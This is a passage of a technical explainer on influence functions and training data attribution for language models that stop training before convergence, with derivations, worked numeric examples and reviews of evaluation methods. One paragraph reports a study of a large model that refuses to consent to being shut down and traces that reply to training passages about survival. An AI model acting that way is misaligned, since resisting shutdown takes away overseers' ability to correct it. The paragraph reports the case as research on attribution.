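# How Initial Parameters Bias Influence Scores in Language Models Not Trained to Convergence

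## Influence scores and the assumption that training reached a minimum

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. An attribution method assigns every training example a number for how much it contributed to a given output. One of the best-known methods, the influence function, comes from the robust statistics of the 1970s. It assumes that the model's parameters are at a minimum of the average training loss, which is rarely true of language models.

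In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained chat models of about seven billion parameters, including LLaMA2-7B-Chat, to summarise articles from XSum, a collection of 204,054 news articles with short reference summaries. Before training, wherever a reference summary mentioned England, they changed the word to "China" with probability one half. They also made three other swaps of the same kind, and the altered entries came to about 2% of the data. The trained model would then sometimes write "China" when summarising an article about England. Because Wu and colleagues had planted the errors, they knew which training examples were responsible for that word, which researchers usually don't know.

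A language model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts the text of example z. Its gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ), gives how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient in many small steps. The base model is the model before this training run (here LLaMA2-7B-Chat), and its parameters are the initial parameters θ_0. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns the base model into a summariser, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during fine-tuning.

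The average training loss over n examples is R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(z_i, θ). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the parameters θ* that make R as small as possible. The gradient of R is zero at θ*, because otherwise a small step against the gradient would reduce R further. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the loss curves upward in each direction away from θ*.

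### The derivation

The obvious way to learn what an example did is to delete it and train again. The influence function replaces that experiment with a derivative. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to modern neural networks, and their appendix gives the standard derivation. Start by adding a small extra weight ε to one training example z_t, and let θ_ε be the parameters that minimise the new objective:

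R(θ) + ε ℓ(z_t, θ)

A positive ε makes the example count for more. Deleting the example amounts to setting ε = −1/n. Since θ_ε is a minimum of the new objective, the gradient of that objective is zero there:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_ε) = 0

For small ε the new minimum lies close to the old one, so a straight-line approximation around θ* will do. Write Δ for the difference θ_ε − θ* and drop products of two small quantities:

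∇R(θ*) + H Δ + ε ∇ℓ(z_t, θ*) ≈ 0

Now comes the line on which everything later depends:

**∇R(θ*) = 0**

It holds by the definition of a minimum, and Koh and Liang spend one sentence on it. With the first term gone, the rest solves to Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t, θ*). Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

dθ_ε/dε at ε = 0 equals −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t, θ*)

A simple example has one parameter θ, training examples that are numbers a_i, and the loss ½(θ − a_i)². The average loss is lowest when θ equals the average of the numbers, θ*. The Hessian is 1, and the influence of example a_t is a_t − θ*. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the minimum is at 4 and the influence of the 10 is 6. Deleting the 10 corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the formula predicts that the minimum moves from 4 to 2.5. It actually moves to 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The predicted move is in the right direction but a quarter too small, because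 removing one of four examples is not an infinitesimal change. With 204,054 examples, this source of error would be negligible.

The initial parameters θ_0 do not appear in the formula. Koh and Liang assume that R is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and every run that reaches it ends at the same parameters regardless of θ_0. The starting point can matter only if training stops before reaching a minimum or if R has more than one. If training stops early, the gradient that the derivation sets to zero is not zero, and the derivation does not justify dropping it. Wu and colleagues propose a correction, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), that reintroduces θ_0 here. Their derivation takes the example's gradient at the final parameters and subtracts a weighted copy of its gradient at θ_0. Wu and colleagues do not name this difference, which is called the "effective gradient" here.

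To get from parameters to behaviour, multiply by the gradient of whatever output f is of interest on a test example z_e. The result is the influence score:

score(z_t, z_e) = −∇f(z_e, θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t, θ*)

Usually f is the loss on the test example. A positive score then means that more weight on z_t would raise the test loss, so z_t is harmful, and a negative score means it is helpful (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). In the XSum case, f could be the loss on the wrong word "China". The corrupted summaries should then have strongly negative scores, since more weight on them makes "China" more probable.

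### The Hessian, damping and gradient similarity

The inverse Hessian accounts for all the other training examples. If a training example pulls the parameters in a direction where the average loss barely changes, the other examples do little to counter it, so its influence is large. For a model with seven billion parameters, the full Hessian would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute in practice. Koh and Liang needed only products of the Hessian with a vector, which take far less computation, and recent work on language models uses a layer-by-layer approximation called EK-FAC.

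The Hessian of a neural network may also have no usable inverse, because the loss can be flat or curve downward in some directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small positive constant λ to every entry on the diagonal. Zhu and Cangelosi recommend combining damping with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that never has negative curvature. Choosing λ is difficult because, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, there may be no true answer to tune it against, and the computation can diverge when λ is too small. Early stopping can leave both a Hessian with negative curvature and a nonzero gradient, and damping addresses only the curvature.

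Many methods for language models drop the Hessian altogether, which leaves

−∇f(z_e, θ*) · ∇ℓ(z_t, θ*)

This is gradient similarity, the dot product of the two examples' gradients, with the minus sign kept so that a negative score still means helpful when f is a loss. Wu and colleagues justify dropping the Hessian by citing the instability of Hessian-based methods on non-convex losses and earlier findings that the Hessian changes the scores little. Koh and Liang had found otherwise in a simple model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful for a test image of a 7 and every 1 as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images never is either. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. This result from one small convex model does not settle how much the Hessian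 matters in a network of billions of parameters, but it shows that dropping the Hessian can reverse the signs of scores. Dropping it also does not remove the assumption about the minimum, since gradient similarity simplifies a formula that already relies on ∇R(θ*) = 0.

### Retraining as the standard of comparison

The influence function approximates the result of leave-one-out retraining, which trains one model on all n training examples and another without example z_t, then compares their losses on a test example. The predicted change in test loss from removing z_t is −1/n times its influence score. (Hammoudeh and Lowd define influence as the change on removal, so their positive values mark helpful examples.) Koh and Liang compared predicted and actual changes for logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, using the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified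 test image, and found that they matched closely. The theory should work in this case because the model's loss is convex and the optimiser can reach the minimum.

Computing leave-one-out values for every training example would take 204,055 training runs for the XSum summariser. The values would still be noisy, because two runs on identical data differ if their random seeds differ, and this variation can hide the effect of removing one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models.

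Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that needs less computation, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is now the usual benchmark. To compute it, one draws equal-sized random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the test example. The attribution method predicts the output for a subset by summing the scores of the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. A value of 1 means that the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation. (Park and colleagues write the influence score without the leading minus sign, so the sign of their formula must be flipped before comparing it with the one above.) They estimate that 100 to 500 trained models are enough. Later researchers often train several models per subset with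 different seeds and average their outputs, which multiplies the computation required. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that using more seeds improved the measured LDS of several baseline methods.

That improvement occurs because noise in the retrained models pulls the correlation towards zero, however good the scores are. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) gives the size of the effect for ordinary correlation, and the rank version behaves much the same. If r is the variance from the seeds divided by the variance from the choice of subset, then averaging over k seeds multiplies the true correlation by 1/√(1 + r/k). The paper reports a median r of 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2. With the customary five seeds, a perfect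 method would reach only about 0.77 on the image classifier and about 0.96 on GPT-2, so a low published LDS is weak evidence against a method unless r is known.

The LDS also tests only sums of individual scores, which cannot express an effect that two examples have only in combination. A nonlinear predictor in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) directly predicted the retrained outputs with a rank correlation of 0.738, while the individual scores derived from it had an LDS of 0.386.

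Leave-one-out retraining and the LDS have faults, but neither requires training to reach a minimum. The retrained models follow the same recipe as the original, including the optimiser and number of passes over the data, and stop at the same point in that recipe. If the influence formula is inaccurate because training ended early, its predictions can therefore disagree with the retraining results.

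### Where language models actually stop

Wu and colleagues write that language model training often doesn't reach the minimum because computing power is limited, the model may overfit or underfit, and the optimisation itself is difficult. Computing power is the most obvious limit, since every further epoch (one pass over the training data) takes as long as the one before and usually brings less improvement. Overfitting also makes the minimum undesirable. Past some point the training loss keeps falling because the model is memorising its examples, while its predictions on new text get worse, so practitioners deliberately stop after a few epochs. The minimum can be hard to reach even for tiny models. Koh and Liang trained a network of 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps and found that it had still not converged.

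Some applications deliberately compute influence scores before training reaches a minimum. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training text that gives rise to induction heads, the components of a language model that continue a pattern seen earlier in the same text. They computed influence scores for a window in the middle of the pretraining of Pythia, a family of openly published models, when these heads were forming. Their appendix repeats the derivation above, including the line that sets ∇R to zero, even though the models were far from the end of training. When they masked the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the data, the heads formed later or more weakly, while masking the same number of random samples made almost no difference. The scores can therefore be useful even when the assumption fails, but it is unclear what quantity they then measure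 and how far to trust their exact size and order. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions did poorly in a broader evaluation on language models, and lists uncertain convergence as one cause, along with approximation errors and a poor match between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

If training had settled at a single minimum, later checkpoints would be nearly identical and would give nearly identical influence scores. When training has not settled, the scores depend on the checkpoint. Drift here means a change in the size, sign or ranking of influence scores for the same examples from one checkpoint to another.

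Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that a training example's influence can change sign during training. They trained a two-layer linear network to list the features of animals and plants. Early on, while the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the training example "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Later, when it had to separate mammals from birds, "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". They found a similar pattern over time when they retrained the network without "dog" and compared losses at each point in training. In Pythia, they found that opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training and a harmful one soon after. The influence among tokens in repeated patterns grew until about step 30,000 and then declined.

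Lee and colleagues obtained the Pythia results with a Bayesian variant of influence scores, which samples many slightly altered copies of the model around a checkpoint and measures how the losses on two examples vary together. Unlike the classical formula, it needs neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian, so a missing minimum cannot by itself explain the sign changes in those results. Drift in classical scores is harder to interpret. Suppose an XSum article scores as helpful after the first epoch and harmful after the fifth. Its effect on the model may really have reversed, as the effect of "dog" did, or the residual gradient may have distorted one score more than the other. The two scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, but retraining without the article could, if training is stopped once after one epoch and once after five.

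## What an influence score measures when training stopped early

When a run stops early, the average training loss still has a slope at the final parameters θ_T. This slope is the residual gradient, g = ∇R(θ_T). The derivation of the influence function sets it to zero, but nothing prevents anyone from evaluating the finished formula at θ_T, where it gives a number for every training example. Koh and Liang worked out what that number means in a short appendix. They consider a single Newton step from θ_T, which is a jump to the lowest point of the quadratic bowl that best fits the loss around θ_T. If example z_t carries a small extra weight ε, the gradient at θ_T becomes g + ε ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T), and the step is approximately

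−H⁻¹ g − ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T)

The term −H⁻¹ g comes from the residual gradient and is the same whichever example is upweighted. The rest is ε times the influence function, evaluated at θ_T instead of at a minimum.

In the earlier example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have the loss ½(θ − a_i)², and the average loss is lowest at θ = 4. If training stops at θ = 2, the residual gradient is 2 − 4 = −2 and the Hessian is 1, so the shared part of the Newton step is +2, which takes the parameter to the minimum. The influence formula gives the four numbers scores of −1, 0, 1 and 8 at θ = 2, and −3, −2, −1 and 6 at the minimum. Stopping early therefore raises every score by 2, which preserves their order but changes the sign of the score for the number 3. Giving that number more weight pulls the parameter up from its current value of 2 but pulls the minimum down from 4.

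This shift comes from a term that Koh and Liang drop. The extra weight changes the Hessian as well as the gradient, so multiplying out the full Newton step gives a further term, ε H⁻¹ H_t H⁻¹ g, where H_t is the Hessian of the example's own loss. They ignore it because it contains the product of ε and g, which are both small if θ_T is close to a minimum. But the influence part is also proportional to ε, so a smaller ε does not make the dropped term relatively less important. For the four numbers the term equals −2ε, and including it turns the 8 back into 6 and the 1 back into −1. The order stays the same here only because all four examples have the same curvature. In a neural network H_t differs between examples, so far from a minimum the dropped term can change their order too.

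Near a minimum, the split justifies comparing training examples with each other at one checkpoint and for one test example. The shared part moves the test loss by −∇f · H⁻¹ g regardless of which training example changes weight, so it cannot affect their ranking. The split does not justify comparing scores between checkpoints, because the residual gradient alone can change them. If the run above had continued from 2 to 3, all four scores would have fallen by 1, and the score of the 3 would have gone from 1 to 0, although the data and the loss were the same. The split also does not predict how the real run would have ended without a given training example. It describes a Newton step from θ_T, but the real run started at θ_0 with the example in the training set, so θ_T already includes the example's effect on training.

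Koh and Liang tested the formula on their small unconverged network by removing each of the 100 training images with the largest scores and continuing training from the final parameters for 30,000 steps. Predicted and actual changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. Adding the same constant to every actual change would not alter the correlation, so this test checks only the part of the step that depends on the example. The case was also favourable for two reasons. The network was probably not far from a minimum, since another 500,000 steps reduced the training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12. The test also used images with large predicted effects, which are the easiest to tell apart from noise.

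The shared part matters much more when measuring the size of the change. Deleting an example means setting ε = −1/n, which divides the example's part of the step by n and leaves the shared part unchanged. If someone deleted one of the 204,054 XSum articles and trained the finished summariser for another epoch, the change in test loss would mostly come from the extra epoch.

### Five differences between influence scores and retraining

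Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this and other mismatches contribute to the disagreement between influence scores and retraining. They ran a series of experiments leading from one to the other, changing one thing at a time.

The chain begins with retraining from θ_0 without the example. Training onward from θ_T without the example gives a different network, and the distance between the two is the warm-start gap. This gap arises partly because a neural network has many minima, and the starting point affects which one training finds. The next step adds a penalty on the distance from θ_T, which is equivalent to damping the Hessian, and the effect of this penalty is the proximity gap. Replacing the training loss with an objective that θ_T already minimises produces the non-convergence gap. The last two differences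 are approximations. The linearisation error comes from replacing the full response to ε with a straight line, and the solver error comes from computing the product with the inverse Hessian only roughly. Bae and colleagues call only these two "errors", because the three gaps separate correct answers to different questions.

For each model, they trained a base network for K epochs, then chose 20 random training examples and deleted them one at a time. Networks that started again from θ_0 trained for 1.5K epochs, and networks that started from θ_T trained for another 0.5K. They measured each difference as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Output scales vary between tasks, so the numbers below are comparable only within a column.

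| Difference | Two-hidden-layer network, images of clothing | ResNet-20, handwritten digits | Two-layer transformer, text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-start gap | 2.97 | 4.43 | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | 0.39 | 4.06 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | 0.41 | 4.94 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.0 |
| Solver error | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3.3 |

For logistic regression, which has one minimum and reached it, all five differences were zero to three decimal places. In the neural networks, the gaps were generally much larger than the errors. The transformer is the closest of these models to a language model in use today. Bae and colleagues stopped training it after ten epochs, much as practitioners do, because it overfits. Its non-convergence gap was the largest of the five differences, but the warm-start gap was only slightly smaller, at 57.9 with a reported spread of 5.1, so the order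 of the two is uncertain. In a separate experiment, they trained a two-hidden-layer network on a tenth of the MNIST digit images for between 100 and 9,000 epochs. The non-convergence gap shrank with longer training, as one would expect if the residual gradient causes it. They did not repeat that experiment with the transformer.

More damping makes the linear system easier to solve and keeps the parameters in a region where the linear approximation is good. This reduces both the solver error and the linearisation error, but it widens the proximity gap, so the disagreement remains. The linearisation error rose sharply when a larger share of the data was removed, which is relevant to the linear datamodeling score because each of its subsets leaves out many examples.

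The warm-start gap compares two networks that each train for 1.5K epochs in total, with the deleted example left out of the last 0.5K. The intended difference is that only one of them saw the example during the first K epochs. The gap therefore includes the example's effect on the original run, which is what leave-one-out retraining is supposed to detect, mixed with small random differences that training amplifies.

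### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then turned the problem around and looked for an objective whose response to reweighting the influence formula does approximate. They named this response the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write h(θ, x_i) for the model's output on input x_i. With extra weight ε on example z_t, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D_i(h(θ, x_i), h(θ_T, x_i)) + ε ℓ(z_t, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_T‖²

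(Their version has a minus sign before ε, because they reduce the example's weight.)

The sum replaces the average training loss. D_i is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output y lies above the straight line that touches the loss at the old output y′:

D_i(y, y′) = L_i(y) − L_i(y′) − ∇L_i(y′) · (y − y′)

Here L_i is the loss on example i as a function of the model's output. This loss must be convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for language models) are. The divergence is then never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. For the squared error ½(y − a_i)², the divergence is ½(y − y′)², which does not depend on the correct answer a_i. For cross-entropy, minimising the sum is the same as training on the original inputs with the model's current predictions as labels. With either loss, the sum penalises changes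 from the model's current predictions on its training data, whether or not those predictions are right.

The term ε ℓ(z_t, θ) reweights the example z_t, as in the classical derivation. The last term penalises movement of the parameters themselves, with strength set by the damping constant λ.

At ε = 0 both penalties are zero at θ_T and cannot be negative anywhere, so θ_T is a minimum of this objective even though it is not a minimum of the training loss. That supplies the line the classical derivation needed. Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating with respect to ε, as before, gives

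dθ/dε at ε = 0 equals −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_T)

where I is the identity matrix and G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Here G is no longer a stand-in for the Hessian, because it is the exact second derivative of the sum of divergences at θ_T. The result is the formula that researchers were already using, with damping and the Gauss-Newton matrix, at parameters that had not converged. The PBRF changes none of the scores. It only changes what they are estimates of.

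When training on the four numbers stops at 2 and there is no damping, the objective is ½(θ − 2)² + ½ε(θ − a_t)², and the response is a_t − 2. The score of +1 for the number 3 is therefore its exact PBRF, while its exact influence on the minimum of the training loss is −1. Neither calculation uses θ_0, so two runs that started from different base models but ended at the same θ_T would have identical PBRFs, even if the example had affected them very differently.

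The PBRF also provides a way to interpret gradient similarity. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that the score reduces to gradient similarity when λ becomes very large, apart from a factor of 1/λ that does not affect the ranking. Gradient similarity is thus the limiting case in which only the distance from θ_T restrains the parameters, and the predictions on the other training examples do not matter.

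### How closely the scores match each standard

Bae and colleagues measured the change in test loss in three ways and compared each measurement with the change that influence functions predict. For a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with retraining from the initial parameters θ_0, 0.22 with further training from the final parameters θ_T, and 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

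The safe reading of the −0.55 is that there was no relation, rather than a negative one. The rank correlation for the same comparison was 0.01, and an appendix table gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment. With only 20 deletions, a few unusual ones can easily produce such differences. Results for other networks were also erratic. For VGG13, an image classifier with 13 layers, the correlation was 0.45 with retraining from θ_0 and −0.28 with further training from θ_T.

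Influence scores agreed closely with the PBRF, with Pearson correlations from 0.81 to 0.99 across five architectures. Rank correlation varied more. It was 0.99 for the two-hidden-layer network but 0.52 for LeNet, a small image classifier. A user who wants to rank all the training examples, and not just find the few with the largest effects, should therefore expect weaker agreement than the Pearson correlations would imply. Bae and colleagues report no such correlations for the transformer, so this evidence comes from image classifiers and, in the appendix, small regression networks.

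The comparison with retraining from θ_0 also differed from the usual leave-one-out test because the second model trained 1.5 times as long as the original. Its test loss therefore reflects extra training as well as the missing example. These experiments don't show how well the scores would have predicted the result of training for K epochs without the example.

### Is the effect of further training a nuisance?

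Bae and colleagues argue that when a model has not converged, an influence score that ignores further training is more useful than the retraining experiment. Much of what changes on retraining, they write, comes from training for longer, but someone who asks about an example wants to know the effect of that example. They illustrate this with a partly trained classifier that separates two groups of points. Removing a point in one corner and continuing to train shifts the whole boundary, because the classifier is still learning to fit the other points. The influence estimate changes the boundary only near the removed point.

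An experiment in their appendix supports part of the argument. They trained onward from θ_T twice instead of once, with and without the deleted example, and took the difference between the resulting parameters as the example's effect. On MNIST this raised the correlation with influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73, and on a dataset about the energy use of buildings from 0.44 to 0.92. So a good part of the disagreement came from further training. Further training must have done more than shift every measurement by the same amount, because such a shift could not have lowered the correlation. One likely reason is that it changes the loss of each test example by a different amount. Another is that it moves the network to a region where the same change in parameters has a different effect on the loss.

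Retraining without the example, using the original recipe and stopping at the original point, also avoids the effect of extra training, and it includes the example's effect from θ_0 onward. The PBRF leaves out the example's effect before θ_T. Suppose the summariser learned something from an XSum article in the first hundred steps and now predicts its summary almost perfectly. The article's gradient at θ_T is close to zero, so its PBRF is too, although the model might have turned out differently without the article.

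The correlation of 0.98 cannot settle this disagreement. The influence estimate is by construction the straight-line approximation to the PBRF, so a high correlation confirms that the approximation and the solver are accurate, but not that the PBRF matches what would have happened in training. The right quantity depends on the use. For the planted errors in XSum, the PBRF corresponds to taking the finished summariser, reducing its fit to one corrupted summary while holding its other predictions nearly fixed, and checking whether "China" becomes less likely. That is a sensible way to search for suspicious training examples. Estimating whether the summariser would have written "China" if it had never been trained on the corrupted summaries requires accounting for the whole training run, as methods such as SOURCE try to do.

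Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) adopted the PBRF in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, which scaled influence functions to language models of 52 billion parameters. They give the same reasons, that large models have no unique minimum and that nobody trains them to convergence. In one of their test cases, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model of 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were about survival and loneliness, and included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. Read as a PBRF, this result means that adjusting the trained model to fit the scene slightly better would make the refusal more likely. It does not show that the model learned to refuse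 from the scene, or that it would have consented if the scene had not been in its training data.

Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They test their approximations against the PBRF and leave open how well the PBRF captures the aspects of training they want to understand. They expect it to miss large changes, such as the formation of complex circuits, because it describes only small movements around the trained parameters. The induction-head experiment by Chen and colleagues is only a partial counterexample, because their scores came from the period when the circuit was forming. Picking out a useful top 10% also requires less accuracy than predicting the size of each effect.

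The PBRF has meanwhile become a standard in its own right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a classical answer to the problem of parameters that are not at a minimum. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) use it instead of retraining to evaluate a new method for estimating the influence of groups of examples. (They write θ_0 for the trained parameters, called θ_T here.) They minimise the PBRF objective numerically once for each of 100 random groups at each group size, then score their estimates against the resulting changes in loss. This is a fair test of how accurately a method approximates the PBRF, but a method that does better on it may or may not be closer to the outcome of retraining.

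The PBRF better suits the purpose of Dixon and colleagues. They steer a trained language model by shifting its internal activations towards those of example texts, and they use influence scores to decide which texts should count most. For that choice, they need to know which texts would strengthen a concept in the current model while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. The history of the training run is irrelevant.

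### Refits that stop too early

Retraining can itself give misleading results if the refit ends too soon, as Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) explain in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*. In their experiments, they changed one training label at a time, refitted the model from its trained parameters, and measured how its predictions shifted. Changing one of n examples alters the gradient of the average loss by an amount proportional to 1/n. If a refit stops while the remaining gradient is of that size, the model's distance from the new minimum is as large as the response the refit was supposed to measure.

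The same arithmetic applies to deleting an example. The parameters change by roughly H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z_t)/n, and the refit's error is roughly H⁻¹ times the remaining gradient. With n = 204,054, the measurement is useful only if the remaining gradient is far below 1/200,000 of a typical example's gradient, and no ordinary fine-tuning run comes close to that.

Geertsema and Geertsema ran every fit until the gradient fell below one millionth or 5% of the median change they were trying to measure, whichever was smaller. For a physics dataset with a million training examples, the limit went as low as 3.8 × 10⁻⁸. Even so, in the worst refit on that dataset, the remaining gradient was 73% as large as the change in gradient caused by the altered label. They argue that such refits do little harm because the shifts involved are small, and their first-order predictions did match the refits on that dataset with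 an R² of 0.991. They did not deliberately stop refits early to measure the damage, so the warning is based on the calculation. Such strict limits were practical because their networks had at most about 41,000 parameters.

This matters for the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found when they trained further from θ_T. Those runs lasted for a fixed number of epochs, not until the gradient had fallen below a set limit. If the remaining gradient were identical in all 20 runs, much of its effect would cancel in the comparison, but random batches make it vary. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from error in the retrained networks rather than in the influence scores. The PBRF is less exposed to this problem because its objective has zero gradient at θ_T before the reweighting. Any movement is a response to the example, so stopping the optimiser too early leaves that response incomplete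 but doesn't obscure it with a larger, unrelated change.

Leave-one-out retraining with a fixed recipe also avoids the problem. It compares two runs stopped after the same amount of training, so any remaining gradient is not an error.

### Local Bayesian influence functions

The Bayesian variant that Lee and colleagues used on Pythia avoids inverting the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single point θ_T with a cloud of parameter settings around it. A setting θ has a probability proportional to

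exp(−Σ ℓ(z_i, θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ_T‖²)

so settings with a low total training loss are more likely, and the constant γ keeps the cloud near the checkpoint. The influence of z_t on an output f is the rate at which the average of f over the cloud changes as the weight of z_t rises. A standard result from statistical physics turns this rate into a covariance:

influence = −Cov(ℓ(z_t, θ), f(θ))

More weight on z_t makes settings with a high loss on z_t less probable. If f tends to be high in those settings, the average of f falls.

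Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance by running ordinary gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards θ_T, and recording the losses along the way. In a quadratic bowl, the sampled parameters spread widely along flat directions and narrowly along steep ones. Their covariance matrix can therefore replace the damped inverse Hessian, which it equals up to scale. Near a well-behaved minimum, the leading term of the new score is the classical score. They applied the method to a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters and report that it predicts retraining results about as well as the best classical approximations. However, the sampling can be biased, and they acknowledge that there is no rigorous rule for choosing γ.

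That choice matters more when training stopped early. Kreer and colleagues assume a local minimum when they set up the problem. The covariance exists without one, but its value still depends on where the checkpoint lies. For the four numbers with θ_T = 2, the centre of the cloud is at (16 + 2γ)/(4 + γ), and the influence of a_t on θ is proportional to a_t minus that centre. When γ is very small, the centre is close to the minimum at 4, and the 3 has a negative influence. As γ grows, the centre moves towards the checkpoint at 2, and the influence of the 3 becomes positive once γ exceeds 4. If γ is large and fixed, the sign also changes as training moves the checkpoint from 2 towards 4. Some of the sign changes that Lee and colleagues found in Pythia with this method could therefore come from the checkpoint's movement towards a minimum, so they need to be interpreted cautiously even though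 the method avoids the inverse Hessian.

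## How the starting parameters enter the response to a training example

The outcome of retraining depends on θ_0, but neither the influence function nor the PBRF uses it. A formula for predicting that outcome therefore has to account for the run from its first step. The unrolled response does this by differentiating θ_T with respect to an example's weight through every training step.

### The derivation

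Gradient descent with step size η subtracts η times the gradient at each step. If example z_t carries a small extra weight ε throughout the run, the update becomes

θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η [∇R(θ_k) + ε ∇ℓ(z_t, θ_k)]

All the parameters after θ_0 now depend on ε. Let u_k be the derivative of θ_k with respect to ε at ε = 0, let g_k be the example's gradient at θ_k, and let H_k be the Hessian of the average loss there. (The plain g in the previous section was the gradient of the average loss, not of one example.) Differentiating the update gives

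u_(k+1) = (I − ηH_k) u_k − η g_k

The starting point is the same for every ε, so u_0 = 0. Each step then adds a new push, −ηg_k, and multiplies whatever the earlier pushes left behind by I − ηH_k. In a direction where the average loss curves upward, and with a small enough step size, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the old pushes shrink. The reason is that once the example has moved a parameter off its course, the rest of the data pulls it back more strongly. After T steps the response is

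u_T = −η Σ (I − ηH_(T−1)) … (I − ηH_(k+1)) g_k, with k running from 0 to T − 1

Multiplying u_T by the gradient of the output f at θ_T gives an influence score. The derivation does not require ∇R to be zero, so it holds no matter when training stops.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, proposed this kind of response for models whose training stops early. They defined an example's influence as the difference between two runs with the same θ_0 and the same batches, except that one run skips the example. The sum above approximates that difference, with terms only for the steps whose batch contains the example. For strongly convex losses, they proved a fixed bound on the approximation error. For other losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little when a neural network is trained for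 many steps.

### A quadratic loss in one dimension

The sum has an exact solution when there is one parameter and the average loss is (h/2)(θ − θ*)², with curvature h. Write r = 1 − ηh. Each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by r, so after k steps the distance is r^k d, where d = θ_0 − θ* is the distance at the start. Let the example's own loss also be quadratic, with curvature a and with gradient g* at the minimum. Its gradient at step k is then g* + a r^k d, and the response is

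u_T = −η Σ r^(T−1−k) (g* + a r^k d)

The part with g* is a geometric series, which adds up to (1 − r^T)/(ηh). In the part with d, the two powers of r multiply to r^(T−1) whatever the value of k, so all T terms are equal. The result is

**u_T = −(g*/h)(1 − r^T) − ηT r^(T−1) a d**

The first term is the influence function at the minimum, −g*/h, multiplied by the fraction of the starting distance that training has covered. When a run starts at the minimum, d = 0 and this term is the whole response.

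The second term is the effect of the starting parameters. Extra weight on the example raises the total curvature from h to h + εa, so the distance left after T steps becomes (1 − η(h + εa))^T d. Its derivative with respect to ε at ε = 0 is −ηT r^(T−1) a d, which is the second term. This term therefore measures how much the example speeds up the approach from θ_0 to the minimum. It is zero if the example's gradient is the same everywhere (a = 0), because such an example does not change the curvature.

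### An example whose influence changes sign

The following calculation is original to this text and can be checked in a spreadsheet. The training data are numbers that average 0, each with the squared loss used earlier, and the example of interest is the number 1. Its loss is (θ − 1)²/2, so h = a = 1, θ* = 0 and g* = −1. The run starts at θ_0 = 5 with step size η = 0.1. At the minimum, the influence of the number 1 is +1, which means that giving it extra weight moves the minimum up.

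| Steps | θ_T | First term | Trace of the start | Exact response | Influence function at θ_T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.74 | 0.65 | −1.94 | −1.29 | −0.74 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.88 | −1.35 | −0.47 | +0.39 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −0.71 | +0.25 | +0.79 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.14 | +0.85 | +0.97 |

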